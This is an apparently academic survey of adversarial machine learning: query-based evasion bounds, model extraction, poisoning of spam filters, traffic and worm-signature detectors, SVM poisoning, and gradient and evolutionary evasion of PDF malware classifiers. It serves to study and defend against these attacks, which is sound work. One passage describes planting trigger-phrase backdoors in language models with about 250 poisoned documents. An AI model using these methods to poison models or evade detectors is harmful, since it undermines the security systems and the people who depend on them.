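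If the classifier blocks all the corners, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything between them, so every successful attack must cost more than C. If one corner passes, the attacker has found an attack that costs C. A binary search on C then narrows the range that contains the minimum cost. Suppose a detector has 50 features and the attacker knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 1,024. Finding an attack within 10% of the minimum takes seven rounds of at most 100 queries each, or at most 700 in total. Nelson and colleagues also found a faster version, which beats Lowd and Meek's line searches on linear classifiers. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than D queries.

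The problem is harder if the legitimate set is the convex one, because that set may touch the diamond somewhere other than a corner. Nelson and colleagues used a random-walk method that needs roughly D⁵ queries as the number of features, D, grows, so doubling the features multiplies the queries by about 32.

The cost function also makes a large difference. If the malicious set is convex and the attacker measures cost as ordinary straight-line distance, the points of equal cost form a sphere, which has no corners to check. Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm then needs, in the worst case, at least

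[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor of 1 + ε. For the same 50 features and 10% margin, this is about 2 × 10¹⁸.

### What a query count says about security

Huang and colleagues argued that a high lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs is significant evidence of security. They also explained why such a bound can overstate or understate how secure a classifier is.

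The theory can make a classifier look safer than it is, because it counts the queries needed for a nearly optimal attack. A spammer can stop at the first message that gets through and still sells the product, and finding one may take far fewer than 2 × 10¹⁸ queries.

The theory can also exaggerate the danger. If a filter has hundreds of thousands of features, even one query per feature may be too many. The theory also assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to write an email that produces those values, which is sometimes impossible. Huang and colleagues suggested asking how little an attacker would need to change an email to evade the filter after a fixed number of queries, which is closer to a real attacker's situation.

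### Query attacks on neural networks

Researchers now call an attack hard-label or decision-based if the attacker sees only the classifier's final answer. The attacker in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) looks for the shortest distance to the decision boundary, a problem close to Lowd and Meek's. The targets are now usually deep networks, whose classes are generally not convex, so the guarantees of Nelson and colleagues don't apply.

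*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes SurFree, a black-box attack that repeatedly picks a random two-dimensional slice through the input space and searches along a circular path within it. Other black-box attackers train a surrogate model and use its gradients. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses SurFree and two other hard-label attacks against election systems, partly because these attacks work with few queries.

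Hard-label attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Stateful defences keep a record of past queries to detect such series. For an attacker, limiting risky queries may matter more than limiting the total. *Rewriting the Budget* criticises existing attacks for treating all queries as equally risky, when those that receive a certain label can be much riskier. A spammer, for instance, might lose an account after too many blocked messages but could send harmless ones freely. One attack designed to avoid risky queries makes about 10 million queries for every 1,000 risky ones.

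Some attackers want the whole model, because its parameters are valuable. In 2020 cryptographers showed how to recover a neural network's weights from its numerical outputs. The first attack that needed only labels followed in 2024, but part of it took exponential time. A polynomial-time version came in 2025, though *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a naive implementation of one step would take weeks of computation. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. Some neurons are active for almost every input, and the difficulty of observing one switch off grows exponentially with the network's depth.

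Ito, Miura and Todo, who raised this objection, later carried out a complete attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Each neuron in these networks outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker collects many of these bends, groups them by neuron, and calculates each neuron's weights from its bends, one layer at a time.

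The networks classified small images of digits or clothing and had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Extraction took about 5 billion queries for the smaller networks and 106 billion for the larger ones, almost all of them used to find bends. The attacker also had to know the network's layout and be able to submit any input, including ones that look nothing like a picture. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than images.

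## Attacks that corrupt the training data

An attacker whose data end up in a classifier's training set can change the rule the classifier learns, rather than having to work around it by sending queries. Many security systems are exposed to corrupted training data because they need fresh examples. Spam filters retrain on incoming mail, and malware researchers gather samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks.

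### Dragging a sphere towards a target

Barreno and colleagues worked out one simple case exactly in their 2006 paper. Their detector accepts any point within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data, so the accepted region is a sphere, and it flags everything outside as an anomaly. From time to time, it adds only the points it has accepted to the training data and recalculates the average.

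The attacker wants the detector to accept a point G that lies outside the sphere, and so submits points where the line from the sphere's centre to G crosses the surface. The detector accepts these points and trains on them, which moves the centre towards G. The attacker can then place the next points a little closer to G.

Suppose the detector starts with N points and retrains after every new one. The first attack point lies one radius from the centre, so it moves the average by 1/(N + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by only 1/(N + 2), because the training set has grown. After M attack points, the centre has moved a distance D, measured in radii, of

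D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)

This sum is always less than the natural logarithm of (N + M)/N, which gives a lower bound on the attacker's effort:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

If G is two radii from the original centre, the centre has to move by one radius, which takes about 1,718 attack points when N = 1,000. If G is four radii away, the centre has to move by three, which takes about 19,086. The number of points needed grows exponentially because the attacker's earlier points are included in the average, so each new point moves it less.

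The attacker needs fewer points if the attack is spread over more retrainings. Moving the detector's centre by one radius takes at least 1,868 points with ten retrainings and 3,000 with two. With a single retraining, no number is enough, because the new average always lies between the old centre and the attack points.

The bound describes a worst case for the defender, in which the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the exact position of the centre, and supplies every new point. In practice, legitimate data would also arrive and slow the centre's movement, so an attacker would usually need more points.

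The detector's protection comes from never discarding old data, but Huang and colleagues point out that this also makes it adapt less and less to normal changes. If it did discard old data, an attacker would need far fewer points. For example, if the detector kept only 1,000 points and each new point replaced one at the current centre, every attack point would move the centre by a thousandth of a radius. A shift of three radii would then take 3,000 points instead of 19,086.

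### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads by then. They assumed that the victim's filter trains on the attacker's emails and always labels them as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

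The filter then pulls the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a neutral value. Without that adjustment, a word that occurs in 20 of a mailbox's 5,000 legitimate messages and none of its 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.83. The same number of attack emails containing a common word, one that occurs in 2,000 of the legitimate messages and 500 of the spam messages, raises its score only from 0.20 to 0.23.

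Rare words are therefore easy to poison, but any particular one is unlikely to appear in the next email. Huang and colleagues explain that the attack still works because most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons every rare word will affect almost every message. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't weaken the effect of the others, so the best attack email contains every possible word.

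Nelson and colleagues approximated this dictionary attack with either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussion posts. They took their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails containing the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 2010 paper with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with attack emails making up 1%. The filter sorted legitimate mail as follows:

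| Words in the attack emails | Delivered | Unsure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contains slang and common misspellings. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, though. Nelson and colleagues calculated that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

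#### Testing each message before training on it

The Berkeley researchers' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message affects the filter. It trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on mail with known labels. If the message causes substantially more errors, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

In the 2010 test, the program repeated this comparison on three samples of mail, each with 100 training messages and 100 test messages. It rejected a message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of ordinary mail. RONI caught every dictionary attack email, and the filter went back to delivering 95% of legitimate mail.

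RONI also rejected 2.8% of harmless legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without any attack, using it lowered the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam blocked from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary spam apparently hurts the filter more than it helps. The larger drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long. Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI might reject a new kind of spam that a user had labelled correctly, which would make the filter slower to learn to block it.

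#### Blocking one expected email

In Nelson and colleagues' example of a focused attack, a contractor sends a client spam that mentions a competitor's name, products and employees, to keep the competitor's bid from reaching the client. In their experiment, the attacker sent 300 emails to a mailbox of 5,000 messages. Guessing 30% of the words in a target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

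RONI offers little protection here. The table gives the share of target emails that still reached the inbox in the 2010 test, with attack emails again making up 1% of the mailbox:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI runs its test before the target email arrives, and the mail it tests on may have little in common with that email. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails.

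Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even if the old thresholds no longer separate them. They trained a filter on half of the mailbox and used the other half to choose new thresholds. Under a dictionary attack, this filter never blocked legitimate mail, though it marked a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked nearly all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mailbox, so the user would have had to sort most of the spam by hand.

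### Making a flood of traffic look normal

The SpamBayes attacks make a filter block too much. Huang and colleagues describe an attack with the opposite aim. The attacker trains a detector to miss a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic to overwhelm it. The detector monitored the links of Abilene, a backbone network, and learned from unlabelled data.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. In a network, traffic on many links rises and falls together, so a few directions describe most normal variation. The detector raised an alarm when a large part of the traffic lay outside those directions.

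An example with two links shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose their traffic volumes always rise and fall together by the same amount, each with a variance of 1. The direction of greatest variation is then the diagonal, and a flood that adds 10 units to the first link alone lies 7.1 units from it. During training, the attacker sends extra traffic over the first link in irregular bursts with a variance of 3. This tilts the direction of greatest variation towards the first link, so the same flood now lies only 2.9 units from it and would not trigger an alarm set to go off at 5.

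In the experiment, the attacker could see the current traffic volume where the extra traffic entered the network. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the links during one week of training raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

A sudden increase might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a gradual version, which they called Boiling Frog. The attacker begins with very little extra traffic and increases it by 1% to 15% each week. The detector retrains weekly on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. Earlier increases have already shifted what the detector accepts as normal, so much of the extra traffic passes and is used in the next round of training. Faster schedules substantially raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. As with the sphere, training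 only on accepted data offers limited protection, because the attacker can influence what the detector accepts.

The researchers' defence, Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can hardly change. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, and their median distance from it is 1. If the 5 becomes 500, the variance grows enormously, but the median distance is still 1. Antidote combines this measure with an alarm threshold that also tolerates outliers. Huang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the effect of the poisoning. They say such methods are generally less efficient, since a procedure that assumes less about its data needs more data to learn equally well.

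### Misleading a generator of worm signatures

A computer worm spreads by exploiting a flaw in other machines' software. Defenders can block it with a signature, such as a list of strings that appear in every copy. A polymorphic worm scrambles most of its content each time it spreads, so only the few bytes the exploit requires stay the same. Polygraph, the detector the red herring attack targeted, looks for those bytes automatically by comparing a pool of suspicious network messages with a pool of innocent ones.

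Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was innocent traffic. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that it tolerated far less noise when an attacker designed the noise. In their attack, the worm sends one or two fake messages with each copy of itself. The fakes come from the same infected machine at about the same time, so a system that collects suspicious traffic tends to collect both.

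Two of Polygraph's three kinds of signature require a set of strings, in any order or in a fixed order. To separate a worm from the noise, Polygraph repeatedly merges the groups of similar messages whose shared strings cause the fewest false alarms on innocent traffic. Each fake therefore contains random strings from the worm copy it is paired with, but not the bytes that the exploit needs. Those strings almost never occur in innocent traffic, so Polygraph tends to merge each worm copy with its fake. The resulting signature requires strings that no other copy contains.

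The remaining kind of signature adds up scores for individual strings, much like naive Bayes. The fakes corrupt these scores by including fragments of text that appears in roughly 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests. For example, "Firefox/0.10.1" yields six overlapping fragments of nine characters, and an innocent request from that browser then collects points for all six. In one test, the best signature that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of innocent requests. Raising its threshold any further made it miss every copy of the worm.

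Polygraph's code wasn't public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They counted an attack as successful only if all three kinds of signature failed at once:

| Fakes per worm copy | Fakes as a share of the pool | Success with one set of text fragments (45 runs) | Success with another set (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44.4% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 62.2% | 85% |

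One fake per copy was thus enough to defeat Polygraph in some runs, but it took two to do so in most of them.

Perdisci and colleagues doubted that simple filtering would stop the attack. A defender could discard messages containing the misleading fragments, but there are many possible fragments, and removing them all might also remove strings that a real signature needs. Letting each byte of a message count towards only one string would weaken overlapping fragments, but an attacker could choose ones that don't overlap. They concluded that Polygraph needed a more reliable way to decide which messages are suspicious.

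#### Correctly labelled data can also mislead

A monitor can run the vulnerable software and check whether a message takes control of it, which excludes the fakes but slows the server considerably. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Polygraph's designers Newsome, Karp and Song, showed that even with this check, an attacker can mislead the learner using genuine, correctly labelled copies of the worm.

In a stronger version of the red herring attack, the worm starts with 400 decoy strings and stops using one whenever the defenders deploy a new signature. Each signature then requires a string that the worm no longer contains, so the signatures miss every copy until the learner has collected 400 samples and no decoys remain.

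This version has to find out when a new signature appears. A simpler one includes each decoy at random with probability p. After s samples, about 400 × pˢ decoys have appeared in every sample and so belong to the signature, and a new copy evades it by lacking any one of them. The expected share of copies that the signature misses is

1 − p^(400 × pˢ)

With p = 0.995, the signature still contains about 147 decoys after 200 samples and misses 52% of new copies. Tests with a real web server exploit matched the formula. The decoys took up no extra room because the exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding.

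Newsome and colleagues then simulated an outbreak with one million vulnerable machines, in which the learner monitored 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. The worm picks addresses at random, so for each sample the learner collects, the worm reaches about one in a thousand of the machines still uninfected. The worm infects about 0.5% of the machines if the learner needs five samples for a good signature, and 33% if the learner needs 400. The random version with p = 0.999 reached 30.5%. The simulation favoured the defenders by assuming new signatures reach every machine instantly.

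Decoys don't work against Polygraph's scoring signatures, because the system sets their threshold from false alarms on innocent traffic, which contains no decoys. Newsome and colleagues attacked these signatures with strings taken from a minority of innocent requests. Suppose ten such strings each occur in 5% of innocent traffic, usually together. Each worm copy includes three of them at random, so each string occurs in 30% of worm samples, six times its rate in innocent traffic. Having all ten strings multiplies an innocent request's estimated odds of being a worm by 6¹⁰, while the three strings in a worm multiply its odds by only 6³. The innocent request therefore scores higher than the worm unless the exploit's own bytes appear in fewer than about one in 280,000 innocent requests. The defender must then either block those innocent requests or let the worm through.

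Newsome and colleagues suggested countering such attacks with training samples from a source other than the attacker, learning methods that withstand malicious data, and analysis of what a string does in an exploit. They did not test any of these.

### Computing the most harmful training point

All these attacks rely on an insight into one particular learner. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses a general search instead. The attacker adds one labelled example to an SVM's training data, and a program searches for the position where that example does the most damage.

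This is a two-level optimisation problem. Let x_c be the attack point, y_c its fixed label, and f the score function of the trained SVM. The attacker solves the outer problem:

maximise Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), over the position of x_c

The sum runs over a separate set of validation examples and is large when the SVM gets many of them wrong or nearly wrong. The inner problem is the defender's ordinary training:

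f = the SVM trained on the original data plus (x_c, y_c)

The attack point x_c affects the sum in the outer formula only by changing f, so the attacker needs to know how moving x_c slightly would change the result of training.

For a very simple learner, an attacker can use basic arithmetic to calculate how moving one training example changes the error. Suppose a classifier puts its threshold halfway between the averages of two classes, and the attacker controls one of the 50 examples in one class. Moving that example by one unit moves the class average by 1/50 and the threshold by 1/100. If the attacker also knows the rate at which the error changes as the threshold moves, multiplying that rate by 1/100 gives the rate at which the error changes as the example moves.

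An SVM has no such direct formula, but its solution satisfies a set of equations. Its score function is

f(x) = Σ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b

where K measures the similarity of two inputs, αⱼ is the influence of training example j and b is a constant. Most examples typically have no influence. Some lie exactly on the margin, where yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1, and the values αⱼyⱼ always add up to zero. If the attack point moves by a tiny amount, these equations must still hold after retraining. Differentiating them produces a system of linear equations, and solving it gives the rate at which each α on the margin and b will change. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the validation error, meaning the direction in which moving x_c increases that error fastest.

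The program uses the gradient as follows:

1. It copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other.
2. It trains the SVM with this point included.
3. It calculates the gradient and moves the point a short distance along it.
4. It updates the SVM and repeats the process until the validation error hardly rises.

The steps must be short because the equations change whenever an example moves onto or off the margin. The search can also stop at a point that is worse for the defender than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

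Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm. The program altered the images in recognisable ways. It straightened the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1, and rounded the bottom of a 9 labelled as an 8. Adding more attack images increased the error further, though the results varied a lot between runs because the data sets were small.

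The attacker in these tests knew the training data and could choose the label. Biggio and colleagues considered it unrealistic for an attacker to know the training data, but noted that a real attacker could use similar data instead. An attacker targeting a spam filter would also have to get the email labelled as planned and find text that produces the calculated feature values. The paper did not test any defences.

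### Shares and absolute numbers

Most of these experiments measured the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data, as Kearns and Li had with their fraction β. Measuring it this way suggests an attacker has to supply more data as the training set grows. SpamBayes's scoring formula shows when that is true.

For example, a common word might occur in 40% of legitimate mail and 10% of spam, which gives it a score of 0.2. To raise the score to 0.5, the attacker has to get the word into 40% of the messages labelled as spam. The number of attack emails this takes is proportional to the amount of spam already in the mailbox, so the attacker needs 2,500 if the mailbox contains 5,000 spams and 25,000 if it contains 50,000.

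Some names, such as that of a new supplier, have never appeared in the mailbox. If the filter's neutral value is 0.5 and carries the weight of one message, ten attack emails containing such a name give it a score of about 0.95. This score depends on the number of attack emails, not the size of the mailbox, because no legitimate message contains the name. An email containing the name may still get through, because the filter also scores its other words.

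Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from public websites where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted a backdoor by adding documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that a model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

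About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attacker who needed even 0.1% would have had to supply hundreds of millions of words, but one person could write or generate 250 documents in a day. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

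As with the supplier's name in the mailbox, clean text contains few or no examples that would teach the model a different response to the trigger phrase. That may be why the amount of clean text mattered so little. The result doesn't imply that 250 documents could make a model worse at ordinary questions, about which it has read a great deal of clean text. It also covers only one simple kind of backdoor, added during pretraining, in models much smaller than the largest in use. For this kind of attack, however, a percentage limit on poisoned data gives false reassurance, because the same 250 documents are a smaller share of a larger training set.

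## Computing attacks on nonlinear classifiers

A spammer can plan an attack on a linear filter by ranking words by weight, because each word changes the score by a fixed amount. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on what else the input contains, so no fixed ranking exists. For this reason, one malware detector seemed almost impossible to evade in 2013. Researchers soon found that an attacker could instead use the slope of the score to choose changes, or have a program try changes on real files.

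### A detector that seemed to resist evasion

Much of this work used malicious PDF files, which exploit flaws in the programs that open them, usually through JavaScript code hidden in the document. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) examined the document's structure instead of this code. A PDF file is roughly a tree of nested objects, and each feature records whether the file contains a particular path through that tree. Malicious files often lack the paths that lead to metadata, for example, because attackers keep the files small.

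Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker knows the trained model but can only add content, since removing any might break the exploit. A decision tree, which asks a series of questions about single features, was so easy to evade that they advised against using one for security. A linear SVM took moderate effort. Their third model was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF), which computes the score

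g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

As before, αᵢ is the influence of training file i and yᵢ is its label. The exponential measures similarity. It equals 1 when x is identical to the training file and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. Each influential training file therefore moves the classifier's output towards its own class, but has much effect only when the input is similar to it.

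To attack this model, Šrndić and Laskov took the file it classified most confidently as benign and copied all of that file's features into 5,000 malicious test files. The number of files the model missed rose from 28 to 30, an increase of 0.04% of the files (the paper prints 0.025%). The same attack succeeded about half the time against the linear SVM. Šrndić and Laskov called this the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" and admitted that they had no rigorous explanation for the RBF model's resistance.

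Copying benign features works well against a linear model because each one adds its negative weight to the score. In the RBF model, the malicious features that remain in the file also matter. Suppose a malicious file has 40 paths and a benign file has 100, with 20 in common. After the attacker adds the other 80 benign paths, the disguised file still has 20 paths that the benign file lacks. With γ = 0.1, the benign file's contribution to the score is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times what it would be for an exact copy. If b shifts the score towards the malicious class, that may be too little to change the classification.

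The experiment also tried only one combination of added paths to disguise each malicious file. The model used 6,087 paths, so a file that already contained 87 of them could in principle receive any of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ combinations. One failed combination is weak evidence of how low the others could score. To find a low score, an attacker needs a search that takes the model's shape into account.

### Following the slope of the score

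Šrndić and Laskov helped to develop such a search in the same year, working with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Earlier work on evasion covered linear and convex-inducing classifiers but left out neural networks and most nonlinear SVMs, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out. The 2013 method works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly enough to have a slope.

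The attacker starts with a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the input x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed. It would be enough to bring the score just below the threshold, but a defender could block such an input by adjusting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore look for the lowest score within the limit.

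The gradient of g gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. For a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights w, which is the same everywhere. For the RBF model, differentiating each exponential gives

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

A small step in the opposite direction lowers the score and moves the input away from nearby malicious training examples and towards nearby legitimate ones.

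A model whose only feature is a keyword's count shows why the attacker has to keep recalculating. The model has one malicious training example with a count of 0 and one legitimate example with a count of 4. Both influences are 1, γ is 0.1 and b is 0.

| Keyword count | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.42 |

The attacker needs only two keywords to bring the score to zero, rather than the five or so estimated from the initial slope, because the slope becomes steeper along the way.

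The full procedure is:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current input.
2. Take a short step against it.
3. If the input is now more than d_max from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat until the objective hardly improves.

When features can take only whole numbers, the program chooses the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

### Pulling the input towards legitimate data

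Gradient descent can get stuck where the score is flat. With γ = 0.1, a training file that differs from the input by 10 in one keyword count contributes only e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, of its maximum to the score. If every training file is that far away, the score is almost constant and its slope gives no useful direction. Neural networks have a similar problem. In the small networks that Biggio and colleagues tested, the gradient includes the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's estimate of the probability that a file is malicious. When g is 0.999, this factor is only about 0.001.

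A classifier also has little evidence about regions that contain no training data. An attacker working with an imperfect copy of the target may find a low score there that the target doesn't share. Biggio and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a second term to the objective:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n known legitimate examples and is larger when x lies close to many of them. The distance d between x and an example was the total difference in their keyword counts, and h was 10 for PDF files. A legitimate file that differs from x by 10 keywords still contributes e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so this term can provide a direction for changing x even where the classifier's score is flat.

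The number λ sets the strength of the pull. If λ is zero, the attacker follows the score alone. A larger value makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect on handwritten digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images. The program altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. It could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the classifier's score fell quickly but the image hardly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The classifier was easy to fool with or without the extra term, which only slowed the attack in this case.

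### Results on PDF files

For a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files and trained each classifier on half of them. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe objects in a file. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. For each number of additions, the researchers measured how many malicious files a classifier missed when it blocked 0.5% of benign ones.

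The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Because the SVM's gradient never changes, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached a limit of 100, then moved on to the next.

The RBF SVM resisted the attack longer, but the attack evaded it too. For some settings of γ, the attack succeeded much more often with the density term, which pulls the search towards legitimate files. Without this term, neural networks looked far more robust than either SVM, because their scores were so flat that the search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. The density term gave the search a direction, and many more files then evaded detection. The networks had looked robust largely because the first attack was weak, and the RBF model's resistance to copied features had a similar cause.

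In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier completely. In a second set, the attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target. Attacks prepared on the surrogate worked on the target only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge. Using the target's labels instead of the true ones made little difference, since the target classified nearly all the files correctly. Biggio and Roli note that these tests showed that attacks can transfer between classifiers before others showed it for deep networks.

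### An attack on a working service

Šrndić and Laskov next attacked PDFrate in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). PDFrate was a public website that rated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. A file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious.

The gradient attack can't work on a random forest directly, because the forest's score jumps when a feature crosses one of the trees' cut-off values and is flat in between. Šrndić and Laskov therefore trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate, attacked that, turned the results into PDF files and uploaded them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, also recommends preparing attacks on a surrogate with a smoother score and then testing them on the target.

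The attacks could change only 68 of PDFrate's 202 features, and could only increase 33 of those. The 100 malicious files they started from were already in PDFrate's training data, and all but three scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score to about 34% with the gradient method, or to about 42% by copying the features of benign files and keeping the best of 30 attempts for each malicious file. Having PDFrate's training data as well lowered the gradient result to 29%, so knowing the features helped the attacker far more than any further knowledge did.

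The gradient attack moved all 100 files far across the decision boundary of the surrogate, an RBF SVM, which went against the conclusion of 2013. Šrndić and Laskov thought the attack would probably have evaded PDFrate perfectly if PDFrate had used that SVM. One of their two surrogates, trained on other data, had misclassified over a quarter of the files before any attack. The other, trained on PDFrate's data, had classified every file correctly, so its result is more convincing. Neither surrogate used the structural paths of the 2013 detector, so the original claim about that detector remained untested.

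They also examined a defence proposed by PDFrate's designers, who added simulated attacks to the training data. This defence worked against the attack the designers had anticipated, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

### Why a feature vector may match no working file

Gradient descent produces a list of desired feature values, but the attacker needs a file. In the spam examples, the conversion is easy because anyone can add a word to an email. In a PDF file, the features depend on one another, and some combinations are impossible. Šrndić and Laskov give the values for one of their attacks on PDFrate, including these:

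| Feature | Original file | Value requested by the attack | Value in the finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Characters in the author's name, added up by type | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A file cannot have a negative size, and a name with 11 characters cannot have a length of zero. The attack also required removing the JavaScript keywords, but the researchers' tool could only add more. Editing the file also changed other features unintentionally. PDFrate recorded the positions of certain keywords as fractions of the file's length, so making the file longer changed those values.

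Šrndić and Laskov translated each feature into a change to the file separately and hoped that the finished file would come close enough to the requested values. To keep the exploit intact, they put the new content where PDFrate would read it but PDF readers would skip it. They checked all the altered files with a separate malware analysis service, which still found the exploits. They acknowledged that a defender who knew what to look for could easily spot the insertions.

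Tests on feature vectors alone can exaggerate the danger of an attack. PDFrate's designers had simulated an attacker by overwriting the most informative features with values typical of benign files, which made detection much worse. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced that result on feature vectors, but when they built actual files, the attack had little effect. They could modify only five of the ten most informative features, and changing those also changed other features.

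An attacker can also start from a harmless file instead of disguising a malicious one. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) inserted malicious content into benign PDF files, whose structure already looked normal. They called this reverse mimicry and demonstrated it with real samples against several detectors. However, they inserted the content by hand, and according to *Automatically Evading Classifiers* by Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), the attack works only for malware with simple payloads.

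### Evolving real files

Xu and colleagues wrote a program that edits real files directly, so it never has to convert a feature vector back into a file. It uses genetic programming, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The program makes random changes to copies of a malicious PDF file, keeps the most promising versions and changes them again. Each change deletes an object, inserts one from a benign file or replaces one object with another.

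The attacker sees the classifier's numerical score but needs only a rough idea of its features. To check that a version still works, the program opens it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records its behaviour, and compares its network activity with that of the original. For PDFrate, the fitness of a version is

fitness = 0.5 − PDFrate's score, if the malicious behaviour remains

and the lowest possible value otherwise. A positive fitness means the file still does harm but has a score below the threshold. The program replaces broken versions with the original file or one of the best versions found so far, and reuses sequences of changes that worked on earlier files.

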